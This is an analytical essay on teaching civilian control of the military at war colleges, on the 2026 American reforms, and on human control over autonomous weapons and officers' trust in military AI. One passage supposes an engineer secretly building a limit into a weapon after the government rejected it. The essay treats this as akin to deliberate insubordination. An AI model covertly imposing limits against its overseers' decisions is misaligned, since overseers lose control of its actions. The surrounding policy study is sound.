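The research supports the second step best. The third step is less certain at a war college, because its civilian students are mostly officials who chose careers in defence or foreign affairs. An officer may decide that the diplomat in his seminar is a sensible exception and go on despising politicians.

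The fourth is the weakest. Civilian control is a rule about who decides, so an officer has to obey a minister he dislikes, whatever his prejudices about civilians as a group. Friendship with civilians can even support military rule. The officers and civilians who studied together at the Brazilian and Pakistani war colleges may have got on well while agreeing that soldiers should supervise elected politicians.

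Allport's equal status is also in tension with what Cohen called the unequal dialogue. The colonel and the diplomat are equals in a seminar, where the better argument should win, but a minister in government may reject the better argument. A mixed course should therefore have students discuss readings as equals, then work through exercises in which a civilian has the final say and sometimes chooses badly.

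Mixed classes still have benefits even if they don't change anyone's respect for politicians. Officers learn how a budget office or an embassy works and whom to call there. Civilians learn to ask better questions about military plans, which strengthens civilian control even if the officers' beliefs stay the same. An evaluator who tests only the officers will miss what the civilians learn.

### What evaluations of joint courses have measured

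The Regional Defense Fellowship Program is a Pentagon programme that educates foreign officers and civilian officials. In *Strategic Alliances and Educational Empowerment*, Hur evaluated it and IMET by interviewing American military and civilian personnel who run the programmes in Colombia, Ethiopia, Georgia, Mexico and Thailand. Hur interviewed at least two people for each country, for 60 to 90 minutes each. The interviewees reported that graduates were generally satisfied, were proud to have attended and were often promoted.

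This is second-hand evidence of satisfaction. The interviewees work on the programmes, and some joined the study because colleagues recommended them. They described what graduates felt, not what they believed about civilian authority. One said that even a course on how to "turn the wrench" would include human rights. That describes the syllabus, but a mechanic may remember only the technical instruction. Hur acknowledges that long-term results are intangible and may take decades to appear.

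The interviews are more useful on who attends. American staff can ask the partner government to nominate more civilians and women. Before 2018, Tigrayans, who then dominated Ethiopia's government, received a disproportionate share of the country's places. A course meant to bring soldiers and civilians together might therefore draw both from one faction. In Mexico, where the armed forces often work with civilian agencies, one interviewee wanted more courses on civil-military relations and fewer on counterterrorism. Negotiating with a country about whom it sends may matter as much as improving the lectures.

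NATO's Defence Education Enhancement Programme works mainly with schools rather than individual students. Educators from allied countries help partner countries revise military courses and adopt teaching methods with more discussion. The obvious measures of success are how many courses were revised, how many instructors were trained, and what the instructors thought of the help. A school could do well on all of these without changing its graduates' beliefs. Because schools join such programmes at different times, an evaluator could survey students at several schools every year and check whether answers changed at each school when it adopted the new course. If answers changed at every school at the same time, something else was probably responsible.

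Measuring friendship has the same limits as measuring satisfaction. An evaluator can count how many officers still call a civilian classmate two years later, which is useful because such a call might stop a dispute from growing. But an officer can also call a friend in another department for help getting around a minister, so the evaluator should use the survey to ask what the calls were about.

### How to mark students

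Instructors can fairly mark whether students know the law, offer a minister workable options and start promptly on a plan they argued against. They shouldn't mark what students believe about civilian authority, because students will give the approved answer. Surveys of belief should be anonymous and separate from the course grade.

American war colleges have traditionally relied on seminar participation and long papers, both of which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wants to replace or reduce. In a speech on 9 November 2026, quoted in RedState's *Hegseth to Unveil 33 New Directives to Overhaul America's Military War Colleges* (2026), he said competitive wargames would replace the 80-page thesis as the main capstone, and he promised hostile oral examinations. An oral examination could suit this subject well, because an examiner who keeps interrupting with bad ideas will find out whether a student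 can stay courteous to a difficult minister, which a polished essay on the right to be wrong would not show.

Rubel, a former director of wargaming, supports bringing games back into the curriculum but opposes using them to weed out officers under pressure, because he thinks games are for exploring problems. Students who know a game affects their promotion will probably avoid unusual plans, and may try to guess what the examiners think of politicians. But serving a minister well in an ungraded game is weak evidence of how an officer will behave when something is at stake. A college could run an ungraded game first, so that students can experiment, and a graded one later.

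### The American changes of 2026

Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, changed who teaches officers and who studies beside them in four main steps during 2026:

| Date | Change | Start |
|---|---|---|
| 6 February | Ends graduate military education, fellowships and certificates at Harvard for active-duty personnel | 2026–27 academic year |
| 27 February | Cancels 93 war-college-level fellowships at 22 institutions | 2026–27 academic year |
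| September | Stops granting tenure to civilian faculty at the service academies | Immediately |
| 9 November | Issues 33 directives for war colleges and staff colleges | Immediately, with later deadlines for some |

The fellowships let senior officers spend a year elsewhere instead of at a war college. Harvard lost 21 fellowships, more than any other institution, and Washington think tanks lost 15 in total. In the Department of War's *Rebuilding the Warrior Ethos in Professional Military Education* (2026), Hegseth argued that highly ranked universities no longer expose officers to several viewpoints. He accused Harvard of bias against military action and of partnerships with foreign adversaries, and said these reduced the return on an expensive education.

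Branch and Cameron (2026) argue against the cuts in *The Hegseth Doctrine?*. They describe war college classes as fairly homogeneous, mostly senior military students, while officers at a school of government study alongside politicians, journalists and foreign officials. They also point out that the 2018 defence strategy criticised military education, not civilian graduate programmes. Both men are Harvard alumni. They focus mainly on strategic judgement and technology, and offer no evidence that a year at Harvard makes an officer more obedient to civilians. ACE, an association that represents American universities, objects in *Military Education Partnerships Under Review* (2026) that the Pentagon published no analysis to support its choices, and warns of political interference in officers' education.

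How the cancellations affect officers' contact with civilians depends on where the officers go instead. The Department of War's *Aligning Senior Service College Opportunities with American Values* (2026) lists 21 possible new partners, including the University of Michigan, Liberty University and Hillsdale College. Most are universities, so officers who went there would still meet civilians. But one criterion for the list is "minimal public expressions in opposition of the Department". Officers have to learn to serve civilians who criticise them, and this criterion selects against the institutions where they would get the most practice. Pakistan's war college also screened its visiting civilian experts.

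The cuts, which remove 93 fellowship places, are also small. The war colleges graduate about 2,000 students a year, according to The American Conservative's *Do Hegseth's Reforms to Military Universities Go Far Enough?* ROTC produces more than 8,500 officers a year on civilian campuses, and ACE says the changes don't affect it. However, the department sends officers it expects to promote on these fellowships, so the cuts could affect a larger share of future generals.

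Hegseth ended new tenure, citing "academic stagnation, faculty complacency" and courses that follow professors' research interests instead of the academies' mission. CBS News' *Hegseth directs military service academies to immediately stop giving tenure* reports that civilians make up about a quarter of West Point's faculty and half of the Naval Academy's. Vice Admiral Yvette Davids, then head of the Naval Academy, had told senators that tenure was a "wonderful recruiting tool". Professors who already have tenure will apparently keep it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Military academies won't give tenure to civilian faculty, Hegseth says*.

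Tenure matters more for teaching civilian control than for teaching engineering, because the instructor may have to tell a class that a serving general broke the norm, or that a defense secretary gave an order of doubtful legality. A professor whose contract is up for renewal may avoid such examples and choose a case from 1951 instead. But tenure can also protect a professor who has taught badly for twenty years.

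The November memorandum supports the teaching of civilian control more than its critics might expect. According to *Hegseth orders military education overhaul targeting 'ideological distractions'*, from the conservative news site The Post Millennial, it requires colleges to base ethics and leadership teaching on constitutional principles, civil-military relations and officers' duties under their oath. Colleges must also use case studies of recent successes and failures. The law doesn't require joint programmes to teach civil-military relations, so the memorandum gives the subject a firmer place on paper.

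Under the same memorandum, war colleges must plan for a faculty in which most full-time members have direct military or defence experience. Former Pentagon civil servants and intelligence officials count, so a college could comply and still employ many civilians. New civilian instructors will work on renewable three-year contracts, and the Pentagon will audit courses, hiring and student assessments. An audit could reveal that a college neglects teaching the Constitution, but it could also make instructors afraid to teach the recent cases the memorandum calls for.

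Hegseth justified the overhaul by saying military education had traded combat readiness for theory and ideology. He also complained of "passive-aggressive institutional resistance" at the colleges, according to Bloomberg. If staff were deliberately waiting for him to leave, they were delaying a civilian's lawful orders at schools that teach officers not to do that. The Post Millennial reports that the memorandum doesn't name any course or instructor as an example of ideology, so his complaint about the teaching is hard to check.

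Critics disagree about what he got wrong. Rubel welcomes the shock but thinks some of the changes replace one presumed ideology with another. Current and former instructors told The American Conservative that the larger problem is that the colleges reward people who don't challenge accepted views. If they are right, a college could remove all ideology and still produce generals who tell a president what he wants to hear.

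The emphasis on victory is another problem. Hegseth told the Naval War College that ethics, diplomacy and other considerations are "in service of victory". But civilians may lawfully decide to limit a war or end it without winning, and an officer who believes that victory comes first may regard such a decision as a mistake to work around. The colleges still may not ignore the memorandum, because the defense secretary is a civilian with authority over them, even when he is wrong. Staff who disagree can say so to him and to Congress when asked, while teaching the new course as well as they can.

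### A plan for testing the course

Suppose a college wants to know whether cases in which norms collide work better than lectures. It could proceed as follows:

1. Choose one main outcome before the course starts, such as the share of officers who say in an anonymous scenario that they would promptly carry out a lawful order after arguing against it.
2. Question everyone, using private codes to match later answers.
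3. Draw lots to decide which seminars get cases and which get lectures, with the same number of hours for both.
4. Repeat the questions at the end and a year later, using different scenarios of similar difficulty.
5. Run an exercise in which a minister rejects the officers' plan, and have observers who don't know which course each officer took rate what they do.

The college then needs to know how many officers to include. Suppose 50 per cent of officers choose the desired answer after lectures, and the college would consider the cases worthwhile if they raised this to 60 per cent. It wants 80 per cent power, which means that if the true difference is 10 points, eight in ten such studies would detect it at the usual 5 per cent significance level. The number needed in each group is about

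2.8² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power.

This calculation assumes that the officers' answers are independent, but members of a seminar share an instructor and hear the same arguments. Statisticians measure how alike they are with the intraclass correlation, which is 0 if officers in the same seminar resemble each other no more than officers in different ones, and 1 if they all answer identically. With seminars of 16 and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the college has to multiply the number of officers by

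1 + (16 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.75.

Each group therefore needs 384 × 1.75 = 672 officers, or 42 seminars. The small correlation accounts for 288 of those officers.

The study needs 84 seminars and 1,344 officers, about two-thirds of the number who graduate from all the American war colleges in a year. If a fifth of the officers skip the final questionnaire, the study needs about 48 seminars per group. One college can't run a study this large in a single year. The Naval War College began its academic year with 477 students, including 104 from other countries, according to the college's *Acting Secretary of the Navy Launches New Academic Year*. Those students would fill about 30 seminars of 16, enough to detect a difference of about 16 points but not 10.

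Colleges can combine their results, or one college can repeat the study for three years. If the outcome is a score instead of a yes or no, accounting for officers' scores on the first questionnaire reduces the number of officers needed. If first and last scores had a correlation of 0.6, each group would need roughly 430 officers, or 27 seminars. Adding officers to each seminar helps much less than adding seminars, because the extra officers hear the same discussion.

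The same 84 seminars can test whether civilians should attend. The college draws lots twice, once for cases or lectures and once for whether three civilian officials join the 16 officers. Each of the four combinations gets 21 seminars, so the test compares 42 seminars with civilians to 42 without. This comparison works if civilians make about the same difference to both kinds of teaching. It requires 126 civilian students, which is probably more than the colleges have available in one year. A college with fewer could put several in some seminars instead of one in each, which would also keep a single diplomat from having to represent the whole civilian government.

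The November memorandum requires war colleges to give individually assessed work most of the weight in grades from 2027–28, and gives them until the following year to fully introduce the final wargame or examination. If they question students in the spring of 2027, they will have a record from before the main changes. They could then choose at random which seminars play the new game first. The required progress reports will show whether colleges have carried out the directives, but officials will need students' answers to know whether the changes did any good.

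## What human control over autonomous weapons asks, and how far it resembles civilian control

A college could use the same kind of trial to test a course on human control, but it would first have to decide what to teach. Few governments reject outright the idea that people should make and answer for the important decisions about a weapon's use of force, but governments disagree about which decisions those are and whether a treaty should protect them.

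The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, counts a weapon as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further input from an operator, even if the operator can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a whole model of tank. A missile that a lieutenant fires at four tanks she has seen on a road is therefore semi-autonomous, while a drone that searches a valley for any tank of that model is autonomous, even if both hit the same tank.

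The difference matters because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Some autonomous weapons use no artificial intelligence, and some armed drones leave every targeting decision to a human pilot.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Under Directive 3000.09, weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. The weapon must then complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get an operator's input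 before continuing.

The phrase is deliberately vague because a ship's missile defences need less supervision than a drone hunting people in a city. But an officer can't tell from it whether she has exercised enough judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for reusing the wording of its 2012 directive without clarifying it.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

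In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official says that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive allows weapons that don't wait for a person's approval, though people usually take "in the loop" to mean that they do. An instructor who repeated the official's summary would be teaching a stricter rule than the department wrote.

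The rule may also change soon. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive by early September. The department does not appear to have published a new version as of early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, and thinks the push to put AI into weapons has shown how little people agree on what an autonomous weapon is.

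Congress may define some of what "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that keeps the phrase but lists what a weapon needs to satisfy it. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected targets. A course could test officers on that list much more easily than on the word "appropriate". The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and in the summer it was uncertain whether the Senate's text would become law.

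### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy whose main theme is speed. Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "imperfect alignment" he probably meant systems that don't quite do what their users intend. He ordered officials to measure how fast they deploy AI, and to field new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use". A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive requirements that don't come from statute. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive parts of it.

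The strategy's public text doesn't mention the directive or human judgment over the use of force. The omission doesn't repeal the directive, but officials now have deadlines and monthly reports for speed and nothing comparable for human judgment.

In April the military also revised its targeting doctrine. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, the new text anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and fully autonomous systems if the speed of war and adversaries' progress require them. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon replied that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The reply and the doctrine can both be true, since the doctrine's chapter concerns the future.

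### "Meaningful human control" in the United Nations talks

In the United Nations talks, campaigners and many governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control". Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people.

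The two phrases can lead to different decisions. Suppose a commander wants to send a drone over 100 square kilometres for six hours to find and destroy radars. She knows what it can recognise and has checked the area for civilians. She could argue that this is an appropriate level of judgment because she made the important choices before launch. Someone applying "meaningful human control" would also ask whether she could predict roughly what it would hit, and whether anyone could call it back in the fifth hour. "Meaningful" implies a minimum that applies in all circumstances, whereas "appropriate" could sometimes require very little. But there is no agreed minimum, so the campaigners' phrase is not much more precise.

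The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that decide by consensus. Before the review conference of November 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules but did not decide whether they should be binding. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, then proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

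The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC called this a missed opportunity. In October, 163 states had supported a General Assembly resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. Many states therefore support having some rules, but states still disagree about whether those rules should be binding.

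The existing law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Allies share that law but write their policies differently. The Cove, an Australian Army site, lists three formulations among Australia's coalition partners, so an Australian officer in a multinational headquarters may have to know a partner's rule as well as Australia's.

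### Duties by role

Several people share the work of human control, so a school can't teach it as a single act. The duties below mostly follow the directive, and the examples are invented.

| Role | Duty | Act that keeps it | Act that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander who authorises use | Decide where, when and against what to use the weapon, knowing its limits | Restricts a drone to one hour over an area she has checked for civilians | Sends it into a town although it has passed tests only in open desert |
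| Operator who can stop an attack | Watch what the weapon is doing and stop it if it departs from the commander's intention | Stops the attack when a bus enters the area | Clears every alert without looking at it |
| Engineer who builds the interface and limits | Show operators the weapon's status clearly and make its limits work | Makes the weapon break off when it can no longer tell where it is | Moves a warning about uncertain targets into a submenu because testers found it annoying |
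| Official who approves fielding | Approve only on evidence that people can use the weapon with judgment in realistic conditions | Returns a system whose operators couldn't stop it in trials | Calls a new targeting algorithm a minor update to avoid another review |

These duties depend on one another much more than the duties of civilian control do. An officer can carry out a president's order properly even if her colleagues are stalling, but an operator can't stop an attack if the engineer gave him a display he can't read. He may also be blamed for a failure that began in a design office two years earlier. So an evaluator should check whether each person had a real chance to do their duty before judging whether they did it.

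The official who approves fielding is under the most visible pressure. In September, Hegseth ordered faster approval of counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than ten days once reviewers have the information, and that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation. Refusing now takes more courage, although an official should be able to explain a refusal, and slow approval can kill soldiers when drones are attacking their base. The official may also have less evidence, because the Pentagon asked Congress to cut the budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds, as Liang reports. Days after the counter-drone memo, Hegseth ordered planning for a new command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous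 Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, so more systems will soon need approval.

Engineers have a different difficulty, since many of them work for companies. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what Liang calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against Anthropic, an AI company, after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. A supplier is outside the chain of command, so refusing a contract isn't insubordination, although officials may reasonably object to a company deciding what the military can do. An engineer who secretly built in a limit after the government had rejected it would have a much weaker case, because he would be acting like an officer who deliberately delays carrying out an order.

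### How the two norms are alike

Both norms require skilled people to leave a decision with the person an authority assigned it to. Believing that another choice would be more effective does not excuse them. A general must carry out a withdrawal even if he is sure that the president is wrong to order it. Similarly, if the rules require a person to be responsible for an attack, a commander must keep one responsible even if she is sure that the software identifies tanks better than her lieutenants.

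However, officers are tempted to break the two kinds of control in opposite ways. A general breaks civilian control by making a decision that belongs to civilian leaders, and a proud officer is more likely to do this. A commander breaks human control by leaving her own decision to the weapon, which is more likely when she is tired or busy.

This difference matters less if the two norms protect the same chain of delegation, from the public through the government to the military. A commander who lets a machine choose targets without limits has passed on authority she was supposed to use herself. Civilians who forbid strikes near a border also depend on weapons staying away from it, so civilian control requires some human control.

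The two norms can still conflict. Suppose the defense secretary lawfully changes the directive to allow less supervision, and a colonel thinks the old rule was better. Civilian control requires her to argue against the change and then follow it, unless using the weapon would violate the law of war. She can't cite human control as a higher duty the way some officers cite their oath. A school that taught human control as a rule above politics would train officers to overrule civilians.

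### Objections to the analogy

Human control is much less settled than civilian control. American officers can find the basis of civilian control in the Constitution, but the main American text on human control is a policy that the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite, and the international text doesn't exist yet. But officers have argued for decades about what civilian control requires, and schools still teach it. Schools could teach the duties in the table now, since all four would make sense under either phrase. They should tell students which parts are law, which are current policy and which are proposals, so that if the policy changes, instructors would have to replace only one part of the course.

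A more serious difference is that people often break human control through inattention rather than disloyalty. The simplified version of Feaver's theory assumes that an officer weighs the gains and costs of shirking, but an operator who doesn't notice the bus isn't weighing anything. Let *a* be the chance that he notices a problem in time, and *w* the chance that he then acts. The chance that he stops a bad attack is

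*a* × *w*.

If *a* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.9, their product is 0.36. A perfect course on the norm could raise *w* to 1, but that would raise the product only to 0.40. If a better display and a lighter workload raised *a* to 0.8 instead, the product would be 0.72.

Early in the war with Iran, an American strike hit a school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The military had labelled the building a military site, reportedly because its data were out of date. It isn't clear what part AI played. If the reports are right, the strike could have happened without anyone defying an order.

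Some breaches are deliberate, as when an engineer hides a warning, an official avoids a review, or a commander uses a weapon outside the conditions in which it was tested. For these people, a professional norm could matter as much as it does for a general. It could also help operators a little, if they come to regard checking as their job rather than an interruption. But a college that taught the norm and ignored automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, would miss the larger part of the operators' problem.

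Combat at machine speed may leave no time for a person to decide. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second that appears 15 kilometres away arrives in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator has five seconds for each. He can still switch the defences off, but he doesn't have time to judge all ten targets.

In such cases people have to decide earlier. The captain decides when to switch the system on, in which direction it may fire and at what kinds of object. Civilian control works in much the same way, since ministers can't approve every shot and set rules of engagement in advance. An early decision is only good while the facts behind it remain true, however. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each hour that civilians will enter an area that was empty when the commander checked it. After one hour the risk is 2 per cent, and after 24 hours it is

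1 − 0.98²⁴ ≈ 0.38, or 38 per cent.

Limits on time and area therefore provide much of the control that the operator has no time to exercise. The argument from speed is also much weaker for attack than for defence, because a ship must respond to an incoming missile at once, while an army hunting for radars can often take another minute to decide.

Military rivalry puts pressure on human control of autonomous weapons that civilian control mostly doesn't face. An army might gain a battlefield advantage if the enemy's weapons wait for human approval, but it gains none when the enemy's generals obey their ministers. Human control will probably be weakest when the external threat is high, whereas Michael Desch thought civilian control was weakest when that threat is low. A survey of officers in peacetime may therefore make human control look safer than it is.

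Armies do keep other rules that put them at a disadvantage against enemies who break them, including the ban on torturing prisoners. They also have selfish reasons to want control, since an enemy can make a weapon attack the wrong thing by jamming or deceiving it. Michael Horowitz, whose job in 2022 was to update the directive, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability. But reliability alone doesn't ensure human control, because a weapon can reliably hit everything it recognises as a truck without anyone having judged whether those trucks were worth attacking. Horowitz himself wants Congress to put the human role into law.

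The pressure also does not determine what every government will do. Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a government gives up little by supporting a protocol that Russia is likely to block.

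### Which of the earlier evidence carries over

The evidence on restraint in war applies better to human control than to civilian control. A commander who accepts a slower attack so that a person can check the target makes much the same choice as the West Point cadets who would risk their own unit to spare civilians. Bell's finding that units followed what their leaders emphasised should also hold for units that use autonomous weapons. The ethics sessions in Iraq suggest that people should be trained by their own leaders shortly before they use a weapon, though that study had no control group. None of this research tested whether someone can stay alert in front of a screen for six hours, so it offers little evidence about operators.

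The Liberian experiment shows the risk of teaching two rules without saying what to do when they conflict. An American officer in 2026 works under a directive that requires human judgment and a strategy that rewards speed. If her instructors don't discuss how to apply both, she will have to work it out during an operation.

The audits of war colleges in Brazil and Pakistan are also useful here, because students there learned from the whole course, not only from the lectures on the constitution. Under the January strategy, military exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI and autonomous systems face a review of their funding, which gives colleges a reason to include such systems in their wargames. If a game scores only how quickly a team destroys targets, students will learn to remove the person from the decision to attack, even if the ethics seminar taught them otherwise.

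Survey methods used to study civilian control, including list experiments and random assignment, can also be used to study human control of autonomous weapons, because they work for any norm. The statistics on coups don't apply, since they concern officers' power over governments.

The earlier research covers only soldiers, officers and cadets, so engineers are its largest gap. Engineers at a company don't swear an officer's oath or attend a war college, and their employer, rather than a promotion board, decides what happens to them if they delay a product to fix its display. Many operators are enlisted and won't attend a war college either. A course for colonels would reach the commanders and some future approving officials, but probably few of the people who build these weapons or watch them in use.

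## What officers and engineers think about autonomous weapons

Surveys on military AI mostly measure trust or willingness to use a system, and neither shows whether someone accepts human control. A captain might trust a drone to tell a tank from a truck and still believe that a person should approve every attack. Another might distrust the drone but launch it because her unit has nothing better. To measure acceptance of human control, researchers have to ask whether a person must stay responsible even when the machine works well.

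An officer who trusts a system too much won't check it, and one who trusts it too little may override it when it is right. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested behaviour and found that West Point cadets were better than the public at judging when to rely on AI.

### Trust at the war colleges

The most detailed evidence on American officers comes from Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College. In October 2023 he surveyed senior officers there and at the Naval War College. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) reports the results, and an earlier summary, *Trust but verify* (Lushenko 2024), says he received nearly 100 usable responses. The officers imagined a large war in which the US Army used a new AI-enabled technology against a powerful enemy. Each rated nine versions of this technology from 1 (strong distrust) to 5 (strong trust).

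It was a conjoint experiment, so the features of the technology varied at random. There were nine: the platform, the purpose, the precision, the degree of autonomy, the number of civilians killed, the number of soldiers saved, the contribution to the mission, the regulation, and which other country used it. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, on which 0.1 equals 0.4 points on the original scale. These were some of the effects:

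| Change in the description | Change in trust |
|---|---|
| From control shared by people and the machine to full autonomy | −0.09 |
| From moderate to maximum precision | +0.11 |
| From strikes to collecting intelligence | +0.07 |
| From no regulation to international regulation | +0.09 |
| From a medium to a high contribution to the mission | +0.05 |
| From 0–2 civilian deaths to the highest number | −0.31 |

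Officers trusted shared control more than either full autonomy or manual operation, so they did not simply want as much human involvement as possible. Their average rating for full autonomy was 0.59, or about 3.4 out of 5, which is slightly on the trusting side of neutral, compared with 0.68 for shared control.

The ratings suggest officers treat human oversight as one desirable feature among several. The gain in trust from maximum precision was slightly larger than the loss from full autonomy, so a very accurate autonomous system could score as well as a less accurate one under shared control. An officer who treated human control as a requirement would object to the autonomous system however accurate it was. The average loss of trust from full autonomy also includes harmless jobs such as relaying messages. Lushenko found that combining full autonomy with strikes reduced trust by 0.12.

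The officers' written comments give reasons that can't be inferred from their ratings. One officer wanted precision above 95 per cent from strike systems with no human to hold accountable, which implies that he might accept one that was accurate enough. Another wrote that AI "should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". Only the second comment expresses a norm of human control, but both officers would probably have given an inaccurate autonomous weapon a low score.

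Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, such as whether to escalate a crisis. But the officers read about a technology that army forces were using in battle, so Lushenko has to argue that trust carries over from one level of war to another. The experiment is better evidence about weapons than about AI that advises a president.

He also emphasises international oversight, though the officers trusted AI about equally under American regulation (0.66) and international regulation (0.67). They seem to have wanted some outside rules but cared less about who wrote them. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI tended to trust it more, but the statistical evidence for this was weak, and it doesn't show that such approval would increase trust.

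### Supporting a weapon without trusting it

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes another experiment at the same two colleges that month, in which officers rated their trust in an AI technology and their support for it. One of five groups read a general description. The other four read that the AI made either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight.

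Officers trusted AI least when it made strategic decisions under machine oversight, 18.8 per cent less than under the general description. The description closest to an autonomous weapon had machines overseeing decisions on the battlefield. Officers' support for this technology was about 6.5 per cent higher than for the general description, and they supported it significantly more than they trusted it.

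Lushenko calls this a serious problem and suggests that officers feel obliged to embrace a kind of warfare they dislike. In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military*, Lushenko discusses this pressure with the philosophers Sparrow and Henschke, and blames it on the generals' message that AI is "game-changing". There are less worrying explanations. A ship's captain may support a missile defence that sometimes fails because the alternative is no defence at all. And if lawful civilian authorities have decided to buy a weapon, the norm of civilian control means officers should try to make it work despite their doubts.

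Human control depends on how officers act on their distrust. A colonel who doubts a weapon might limit it to one hour over empty desert, or she might leave her lieutenants to discover its faults. The survey did not include a question about the limits officers would set, which could have distinguished these two responses.

Officers with more education trusted the technology less. Sceptical people may be more likely to seek another degree, so the difference may not come from what war colleges teach.

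### Are cadets more trusting?

In November 2023 Lushenko gave his conjoint survey to nearly 500 ROTC cadets, who trusted AI more than the war college officers did. He reports that they were also more willing to work with systems that misidentified more targets, particularly when the systems contributed most to the mission. This willingness is more worrying for anyone who teaches human control than the general difference in trust, because the cadets were willing to accept errors in exchange for success.

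It isn't clear whether these cadets will change their minds. The colonels may be more sceptical because they have seen equipment fail in combat, in which case the cadets will probably become more sceptical with experience too. But if people who grew up with computers trust machines more all their lives, future war college classes will be more trusting too. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets’ Attitudes About Future War* (2024), which Lushenko wrote with the philosopher Robert Sparrow, examines the common assumption that junior personnel will trust AI. In the podcast, Sparrow warns against deferring to young people on this subject, because familiarity with a technology can make people less critical of it.

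Lushenko also claims in the podcast that cadets "can be trained" to trust battlefield AI under machine supervision. His ROTC survey varied the systems that cadets read about, not their training, so it can't support that claim. Even if he is right, a school should want cadets to trust each system only as far as it is reliable.

### Finland: what officers would accept

For their 2026 conference paper, *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, Turunen and Keinonen surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course between 2023 and 2025. They received 134 responses, 69 per cent of the officers they invited, a much higher rate than in the American surveys of dissent. The officers had typically served for ten to fifteen years. They rated statements about what AI could or should do, and about two-thirds chose to explain their answers.

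The Finnish survey comes closer than Lushenko's to measuring belief in human control. Officers considered whether AI could run a limited operation by itself, including giving orders to soldiers. Many answered that a human must be responsible for lethal force. Others thought AI could issue an order when there was practically no alternative, and some suggested that it could command autonomous systems but not people. That would keep soldiers under human command, but it might let one machine send another to attack.

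Turunen and Keinonen summarise the officers' position as support for AI in demanding tasks as long as a person stays "on the loop", supervising and able to step in. But in many of the comments they describe, officers want people to make the final decision. An officer who wants to supervise ten drones disagrees with one who wants to approve every shot about what human control requires, but Turunen and Keinonen group them together in their summary.

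Officers also had to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved something similar. This kept the answers from becoming arguments about Finnish law. It also removed two of the main reasons an officer might refuse, so officers may be less permissive in practice than the survey suggests.

In autumn 2025, most of the officers opposed limiting the military's AI to routine data collection and monitoring, a marked change from the earlier survey. They wanted to use AI as widely as possible and argued that limits would give an adversary the advantage. These were different students, but the war in Ukraine and better AI could easily have changed opinion among officers generally.

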